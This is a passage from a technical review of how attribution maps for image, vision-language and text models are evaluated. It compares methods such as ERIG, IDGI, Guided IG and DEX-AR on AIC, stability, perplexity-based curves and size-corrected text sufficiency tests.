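Both the 2023 and the 2026 tests used 200 steps, so the number of steps can't explain the reversal. Software is a more plausible cause, because Guided IG scores poorly in both PyTorch tests on ImageNet and its maps are known to differ even between a GPU and a CPU. But on the pet photographs, Guided IG beats Blur IG on all five networks, by 0.022 to 0.161. If the researchers used the same code for both sets of photographs, software can't be the whole explanation. The networks tested on the pet photographs also had extra training on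 that dataset, so either the photographs or the networks could account for the different result.

Another possible explanation is that AIC starts from a blurred picture, which may favour Blur IG. The *IDGI* version of insertion starts from black, and there Guided IG beats Blur IG on five of the six ImageNet networks, with the same maps that lose on AIC. But Blur IG did not come out ahead on the pets, or on the MS-SSIM axis in 2023, despite the blurred start.

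The reference might also differ in practice. The appendix calls the default reference "zero", which is black in ordinary pixel values but medium grey if the software has already subtracted the average colour. The difference would affect IG and Guided IG but not Blur IG, which needs no separate reference. Across twelve references, ERIG's AIC area on ResNet101 ranged from 0.645 to 0.688, a wider range than the gap between ERIG and IG. Myana and colleagues reply that the comparison is still fair because all the methods share one reference. That would be true if every method responded to the reference in the same way, but they varied it only for ERIG.

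Running both software versions of Guided IG on the same network and photographs would isolate the effect of the code. Until someone does this, it remains unclear whether Guided IG or Blur IG scores higher on AIC.

### What the gain in stability measures

Myana and colleagues report that ERIG is about 47 times as stable as the next-best method, averaging 55 times on the six ImageNet networks and 38 times on the five pet networks. For ImageNet, they took 100 photographs, made 50 copies of each with random noise of up to 0.1 in every input value, and recorded the largest change in the map. One measure uses the absolute change. Another divides it by the overall size of the map, and also allows for the size of the noise relative to the photograph. These are the results on ResNet101, where lower is better:

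| Method | Largest change | Largest relative change |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.687 | 30.3 |
| Blur IG | 0.175 | 12.5 |
| IDGI | 0.0100 | 18.7 |
| ERIG | 0.000086 | 1.07 |

ERIG's advantage over the next-best method is much smaller on the relative measure, between 1.4 and 13 times on ImageNet. On one of the pet transformers, ERIG was the least stable of the six methods by this measure.

The two columns suggest that ERIG's maps are also flatter. ERIG's change is 116 times smaller than IDGI's in absolute terms but only about 17 times smaller in relative terms, so its map must be roughly seven times smaller in overall size (the square root of the summed squares). The scores in both maps add up to the same total, so the smaller size means that ERIG's scores are spread more evenly.

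The formula points the same way. When the squared gradients are small compared with the temperature, the weights for $N$ input values are approximately

$$w_{ij} \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{g_{ij}^2 - \overline{g_j^2}}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\overline{g_j^2}$ is the average squared gradient at that step. Every value gets an equal share plus a small correction. A higher temperature shrinks the correction, and with it the effect of noisy gradients, but leaves the order of the weights alone. Myana and colleagues prove a related bound. Leaving out smaller terms, the part of a map's change that comes from changes in the weights is at most

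$$\frac{L_f^2\, L_g\, |\Gamma|}{2\tau}\,\lVert \eta \rVert$$

Here $\lVert \eta \rVert$ is the size of the noise, $|\Gamma|$ is the length of the path, and $L_f$ and $L_g$ are limits on how fast the score and its gradient can change. Doubling the temperature halves the bound. For real networks the two limits are too hard to compute, so the researchers chose the temperature by experiment.

### Whether AIC should register stability

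The researchers explain that the two results differ because AIC, insertion and deletion depend only on the order of the pixels, so noise that doesn't change that order can't affect them.

A map's absolute stability can improve greatly without any improvement in how it ranks pixels by importance. Multiplying an IDGI map by 0.01 and spreading the other 99 per cent of its total evenly over all the pixels leaves their order unchanged, so the AIC area on ResNet101 is still 0.657. But the largest change under noise falls from 0.0100 to about 0.0001, close to ERIG's figure. ERIG does more than this, because its ranking also differs from IDGI's.

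The same caution applies to part of ERIG's reported gain in marking objects. That test scales each map from 0 to 1, keeps the pixels above a series of thresholds, and measures their overlap with the object's outline. IDGI has the lowest overlap on all six ImageNet networks because a few extremely high values leave most of its pixels below the thresholds. However, *IDGI* measured agreement with annotations by the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on the order of the pixels' values. By that measure, IDGI improved on IG for all eleven networks, for example from 0.679 to 0.811 on InceptionV3.

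AIC can also give a higher score to a much less stable map. In one experiment, Myana and colleagues lowered ERIG's temperature from $10^{10}$ to $10^{-10}$ along the path. On ResNet101, the AIC area rose from 0.661 to 0.679, but the map's largest change under noise grew about 700-fold. The deletion area, where lower is better, rose from 0.327 to 0.673.

This is a defect only if AIC is supposed to measure the overall quality of an explanation. AIC tests whether the top-ranked pixels of one photograph bring back the classifier's answer, whereas stability concerns the maps of two nearly identical photographs. In the picture of two terriers, a little noise might move the top-ranked pixels from the left dog to the right one. If either dog is enough for the label, both maps should get a good AIC score. Someone who saw both maps could still reasonably object that neither shows that the other dog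 would also be enough.

Stability is also not always desirable. If the noise changes which pixels the network relies on, an accurate map should change too, and a map that gave every pixel the same score would be stable but useless. Myana and colleagues acknowledge that stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness. It seems best to treat stability as a separate property and report it next to AIC. To test whether instability harms the ranking, an evaluator could make the map from the noisy copy, use it to restore the original photograph, and measure how much the AIC area falls.

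Some evidence suggests that ERIG has a benefit beyond steadiness. FunnyBirds is a benchmark of artificial birds assembled from known parts, so researchers can remove a wing or a beak cleanly. When only the parts a map marked as important remained, the classifier kept its answer slightly more often with IDGI's maps than with ERIG's on all three networks, for instance 95.8 against 95.1 per cent on ResNet-50. But ERIG was better at leaving out parts the network ignored, scoring 0.872 against IDGI's 0.788.

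### How many photographs a small difference needs

The appendix shows how AIC varies from photograph to photograph, and the middle halves of the distributions for ERIG and its strongest rival overlap substantially. That alone does not make the difference between their averages unreliable. Both methods explain the same photographs, so the relevant quantity is the difference on each photograph. If those differences have a standard deviation $s$, the number of photographs needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true average difference $\delta$, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, is about

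$$n = \left(\frac{2.8\, s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The paper does not report $s$. For two assumed values, the gaps in the AIC table would need these sample sizes:

| Gap | Size | Photographs if $s = 0.10$ | Photographs if $s = 0.20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG over ERIG, ResNet101 | 0.0228 | 150 | 600 |
| IDGI over ERIG, DeiT3 | 0.0064 | 1,900 | 7,700 |
| ERIG over IDGI, MobileNetV4 | 0.0011 | 65,000 | 260,000 |

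Detecting the last gap would take more photographs than the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. The researchers used random subsets of it and do not state how many photographs they used for AIC. With 1,000 photographs and $s = 0.10$, a 95 per cent interval around a difference would extend about 0.006 either way, roughly the size of the gap on DeiT3.

When the curves pool bokeh images from many photographs, individual photographs don't have their own areas. An evaluator can instead draw a new sample of photographs at random, with repeats, rebuild both curves, and record the difference between their areas. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the differences gives the interval. The evaluator should sample whole photographs, because the 25 bokeh images from one photograph are too similar to count as separate observations.

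Testing more photographs makes the result more certain only for the networks tested. A claim about networks in general also depends on how much the difference varies between networks. Across the six networks in the main table, ERIG's AIC area is on average 0.003 below IDGI's, with a 95 per cent interval for the difference from about −0.009 to 0.002. This interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with no difference.

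Nishankar and colleagues account for this variation in their August 2026 benchmark, which tests 13 attribution methods on eight networks but does not include SIC or AIC. They rank the eleven methods that work on every network and compare their average ranks. With eight networks, the average ranks of two methods must differ by at least 5.34 places, almost half of the scale, for the test to distinguish them. The same test on the AIC table, which has six methods and six networks, requires a difference of about 3.1 places. It would distinguish IDGI, with an average rank of 1.5, from Guided IG (5.0) and SmoothGrad (6.0), but not from IG (3.2) or Blur IG (3.5).

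### Rankings on different kinds of network

The benchmark's main purpose was to test whether rankings made on convolutional networks also hold for transformers. Nishankar and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one convolutional network (ResNet-50) and seven transformers of various designs, some with convolutional layers. Their clearest results come from the Pointing Game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object.

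The rankings carried over only weakly from one network to another. The average rank correlation between pairs of networks was 0.35, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.21 to 0.48, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Between ResNet-50 and the transformer EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the box on 98 per cent of photographs with ResNet-50 but on only 55 per cent with EfficientViT-B2, below the 61 per cent for a random point. EfficientViT-B2 uses linear attention, which needs less computation to combine information from the whole picture. The researchers found that its last layer varies less from place to place than another transformer's, and they think this leads Grad-CAM to put its peak in the wrong place.

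The Pointing Game is easy to pass because the boxes are large and usually central. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured the share of each map that fell inside the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM's share also dropped, from 0.58 on ResNet-50 to 0.27 on EfficientViT-B2, compared with 0.18 for a random map. Both measures test location, so neither directly shows which map is more faithful.

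Because the benchmark includes only one convolutional network, it also can't show how well rankings carry over from one convolutional network to another. The low average correlation includes pairs of transformers, so the difference between the two families doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

The AIC areas from Myana and colleagues agree much more across their six ImageNet networks, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 between networks. The six methods rank in the same order on EfficientNet, which is convolutional, as on the transformer ViT-Base. ResNet101 agrees less with the others, with an average correlation of 0.68. Part of the agreement comes from the choice of methods, because Guided IG and SmoothGrad take the last two places on every network. The comparison also leaves out Grad-CAM and XRAI, which led the 2019 test on two convolutional networks. Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT-B2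 is a good reason to repeat that test on a transformer with linear attention.

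## From class labels to generated text: the perplexity version

The networks in the earlier tests, including the transformers, pick one label from a fixed list. A vision-language model takes a picture and a prompt and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which presents a method for explaining such models, notes that their answers can run to several sentences, so there is no single class score for SIC to measure. DEX-AR, an attribution method from March 2026, includes a version of the curve that uses perplexity instead.

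### Why one softmax ratio is not enough

A vision-language model computes a new softmax over its whole vocabulary for each token it generates. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. If a partly hidden picture reduces every token's probability to 90 per cent of its original value, a two-token answer keeps 81 per cent of its probability, while a twenty-token answer keeps only 12 per cent.

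Perplexity removes the effect of length by averaging over tokens. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens and a picture $I$,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid I) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, I)\right)$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. For two tokens this is $1/\sqrt{p_1 p_2}$. If a model gives "Norfolk" a probability of 0.50 and then gives "terrier" 0.98, the perplexity is $1/\sqrt{0.49} \approx 1.43$. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and 1 is the minimum.

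AIC is harder to apply to generated text because someone has to decide whether a written answer is correct. DEX-AR gives the example of a coucal that a model calls "a bird" once part of the picture is hidden. A measure based on matching words would penalise that answer heavily. In the paper's first trials, a measure based on similar meaning gave generic descriptions of blurred pictures too much credit. DEX-AR therefore fixes the correct answer in advance and measures how well the model predicts it.

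### How DEX-AR makes its maps

DEX-AR makes one map per token. At every layer, it estimates the score of the token being generated and takes the gradient of that score with respect to the model's attention to each image patch. It discards negative gradients and gives more weight to the attention heads (the parallel units within a layer) that focus on the picture. It then combines the token maps into one map for the whole answer, giving little weight to tokens that the model predicts mainly from the preceding text. In one caption, the model generated "suitcase" as two tokens, "suit" and "case". The map for "suit" highlighted a pile of suitcases, while the map for "case" was almost empty because "case" is easy to predict from "suit".

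### The Perplexity Information Curve

The curve starts from an obscured picture and reveals regions in order of attribution. At each stage the test records the WebP file size and the perplexity of the correct answer, and it rescales both so that the obscured picture counts as 0 and the original as 1. The rescaled file size is the horizontal axis, $u$, as before. For perplexity, with $I_0$ for the obscured picture, $I_p$ for the picture with a share $p$ of its pixels revealed and $I_1$ for the original, the formula is

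$$v_p = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid I_p) - \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid I_0)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid I_1) - \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid I_0)}$$

The score is the area under $v$ plotted against $u$, and higher is better. The rescaling is what turns perplexity the right way up. Perplexity normally falls as the picture returns, so the top and bottom of the fraction are both negative, and $v$ rises from 0 to 1. In this invented example the file sizes are 20, 44 and 100 kilobytes:

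| Picture | P("Norfolk") | P("terrier") after "Norfolk" | Perplexity | $v$ | $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscured | 0.002 | 0.80 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Partly revealed | 0.05 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Original | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.43 | 1 | 1 |

The area is $0.3 \times 0.425 + 0.7 \times 0.925 \approx 0.77$.

The value $v = 0.85$ is high for a partly revealed picture on which the probability of the full answer is only 0.04, or 8 per cent of the 0.49 for the original. Perplexity falls fastest when the answer's probability rises from very low to merely low, so most of the increase in $v$ comes from that first step. On the same pictures, plotting the probability ratio, as SIC does, would give an area of 0.39, and rescaling the average log-probability would give 0.63. *Saliency-R1* (2026) rescales the average log-probability from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with the blank image and the original as its two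 reference points, but it reports the result at fixed shares of pixels (5, 15 and 30 per cent) and does not use file size.

The formula has no lower bound either. A softmax ratio can't go below 0, but a misleading fragment could raise the example's perplexity from 25 to 100, which would make $v$ about −3.2. If the test averages over photographs, a few such cases could lower the area a lot. The description doesn't specify whether to use an average or a median, or whether to clip $v$.

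The value $v$ is also unstable when a model can guess the answer to a question from its wording. The two reference perplexities are then nearly equal, so the denominator is close to zero and small fluctuations produce large values of $v$. If the original picture makes the correct answer *less* likely than the obscured one does, the denominator changes sign and higher perplexity raises the curve.

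### A grey start or a blurred one

In the text, the curve starts from a picture with every pixel set to the dataset's average colour, but the formula in the same passage labels this picture "blur". The label may have come from a separate insertion test in the same work, which starts from a heavy Gaussian blur, or the researchers may have used "blur" for any obscured picture.

The average colour seems more likely, since the prose spells it out, but the published areas can't settle it.

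Starting from a flat colour risks leaking the mask. The choice between flat colour and blur also affects the scale, because there is less perplexity to recover when the model can already guess the answer from the blurred image.

### What the areas show

The researchers tested DEX-AR on four models (LLaVA-1.5, BakLLaVA, PaliGemma and Florence-2), with 5,000 ImageNet photographs and 1,000 picture-and-question pairs from a collection called VQAv2. They report the Perplexity Information Curve only for BakLLaVA on ImageNet. Their main test removes pixels instead, replacing them with the average colour, and takes the area under the ratio of the new perplexity to the original one. Rollout combines attention across layers without using gradients, and CheferCAM combines attention with gradients:

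| Method on BakLLaVA | Perplexity Information Curve (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) | Top-ranked pixels removed first (higher is better) | Lowest-ranked removed first (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEX-AR | 0.72 | 0.13 | 18.10 | 2.48 |
| Rollout | 0.69 | 0.14 | 6.13 | 3.12 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.65 | 0.18 | 12.60 | 3.74 |
| IIA | 0.65 | 0.18 | 11.08 | 3.77 |
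| RISE | 0.65 | 0.21 | 6.39 | 3.87 |
| CheferCAM | 0.64 | 0.19 | 11.15 | 4.07 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.20 | 7.49 | 4.39 |
| IG | 0.44 | 0.32 | 13.50 | 12.77 |

DEX-AR leads in every column, but on the curve it beats Rollout by only 0.03, and the next five methods are within 0.01 of one another. Rollout comes second on the curve but last when its top-ranked pixels are removed. Restoring its regions seems to bring the answer back nearly as well as restoring DEX-AR's, but the answer seems to depend on them much less. The comparison includes no random map, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.64 to 0.72 even a random ranking would get.

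The usual penalty that file size imposes on scattered pixels can't fully explain IG's low score on the curve, because IG also comes last on insertion, which counts pixels. IG comes second in the removal test, but removing its lowest-ranked pixels did almost as much damage as removing its highest-ranked ones (12.77 against 13.50). The damage therefore probably came more from scattering grey dots across the picture than from finding the evidence.

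Results on the other models raise a doubt about the measure itself. The removal test runs from 0 to 90 per cent of the pixels, so a perplexity that never changed would give an area of 0.9. On ImageNet, all eight methods score between 0.78 and 0.85 with Florence-2, which means that hiding the supposedly important pixels made the correct answer slightly easier to predict on average. This may be because the standard Florence-2 prompt asks for a detailed description, and a bare class name is an odd reply to that. On VQAv2, all the methods score between 0.88 and 0.93 with LLaVA-1.5, which suggests that the model answered many of the questions without much help from the picture. A Perplexity Information Curve would be least reliable in these cases.

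The test also scores the correct answer, which may not be the answer the model would have written. The DEX-AR paper notes that vision-language models rarely produce ImageNet's exact class names. If a map explains why a model wrote "a small brown dog", the perplexity of "Norfolk terrier" tests the map only indirectly. *Saliency-R1* avoids this problem by scoring the model's own output.

Averaging over tokens is also a problem for long answers. Perplexity counts "case" as much as "suit", although DEX-AR gives "case" almost no weight in its map. If a sentence is mostly connecting words, the few tokens that depend on the picture could have little effect on the average. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) scores one object word at a time and holds the rest of the response fixed. On the model Qwen2-VL-2B, restoring the top 30 per cent of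 regions raised the target word's log-probability by 2.825, compared with 2.792 for the strongest rival method. If the logarithms are natural, both increases make the word about 16 or 17 times as likely.

### Equal amounts of text

The problem that the file-size axis was meant to solve also arose in work on text-only language models. Two existing tests, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness, randomly blank out parts of each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, instead of deleting whole words. In the sufficiency test, a word's attribution score sets the chance that each part is kept. A method that gives high scores to everything therefore keeps more of the text, and the model's output stays closer to the original.

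A study from January 2026 measured how large this effect was on film reviews, using a Llama model with 8 billion parameters:

| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| IG | 18 | 0.089 |
| Plain gradients | 21 | 0.087 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Grad-ELLM, the study's own attribution method, combines gradients with attention. Value Zeroing measures what happens when the model loses a word's content. Random scores beat every established method in the comparison, apparently because they kept about four times as much text as most of those methods.

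The correction fixes the amount of text before the comparison starts. If $q_i$ is the chance of keeping word $i$ and the text has $N$ words, every method's scores have to be transformed so that

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i = \pi$$

for the same $\pi$. The study repeats this for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve.

An invented five-word review shows the effect. Two maps rank the words identically, but one gives high scores throughout:

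| Word | Dense map, before | Sparse map, before | Dense map, $\pi = 0.4$ | Sparse map, $\pi = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| film | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| is | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| never | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| boring | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Words kept on average | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Before the correction, the dense map is more likely to keep both decisive words because it keeps more words overall. Once each map keeps two words on average, the sparse map is much more likely to keep both. Multiplying the scores by a constant is enough here, but keeping more text this way would push some probabilities above 1, so a general correction needs a transformation that keeps them between 0 and 1.

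After the correction, random scores came last for sufficiency on the film reviews with both models, Llama and Mistral. Value Zeroing, which had been last before the correction, came first on one model and second on the other. Grad-ELLM lost its lead and, on both models, ranked seventh of nine methods on average over five datasets. No method was clearly best for sufficiency.

Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. On one model, though, its lead depends on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions where the scores are several times larger than on the other four datasets. Without BoolQ, its average there ranks fourth. On the sufficiency curves, most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the text remained. The researchers can't tell whether the models needed that much context or the methods had put the top words in the wrong order.

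### What replaces file size

Both SIC and the corrected text tests compare explanations at equal amounts of retained input. SIC restores pixels and then measures the file size to place the result on the axis, while the text tests set the amount first and adjust each map to meet it. Setting the amount first is useful in practice because it gives every method a value at every level, whereas grainy maps can leave gaps on SIC's file-size axis. An image test could also set the amount first, by restoring pixels until the picture reached a target file size.

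For text, explanations are compared at the same expected share of words kept. This is closer to counting pixels than to measuring compressed size, so Kapishnikov and colleagues' objection to counting pixels applies here too. Some words give the model much more information than others, but keeping "never" counts the same as keeping "the". Ordinary file compression would be a poor substitute, since short texts compress badly and a half-erased embedding isn't text that a program can compress.

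A closer equivalent would count the bits needed to encode each retained word using a language model's predictions, $-\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$. A word with a probability of 0.5 would take 1 bit, and one with a probability of 0.001 would take about 10. Predictable words would add almost no bits, much like smooth areas in a compressed picture. But the count would depend on which language model was used, and on whether its context included the words that the test had removed. Surprising words, which often decide the answer, would also take the most bits.
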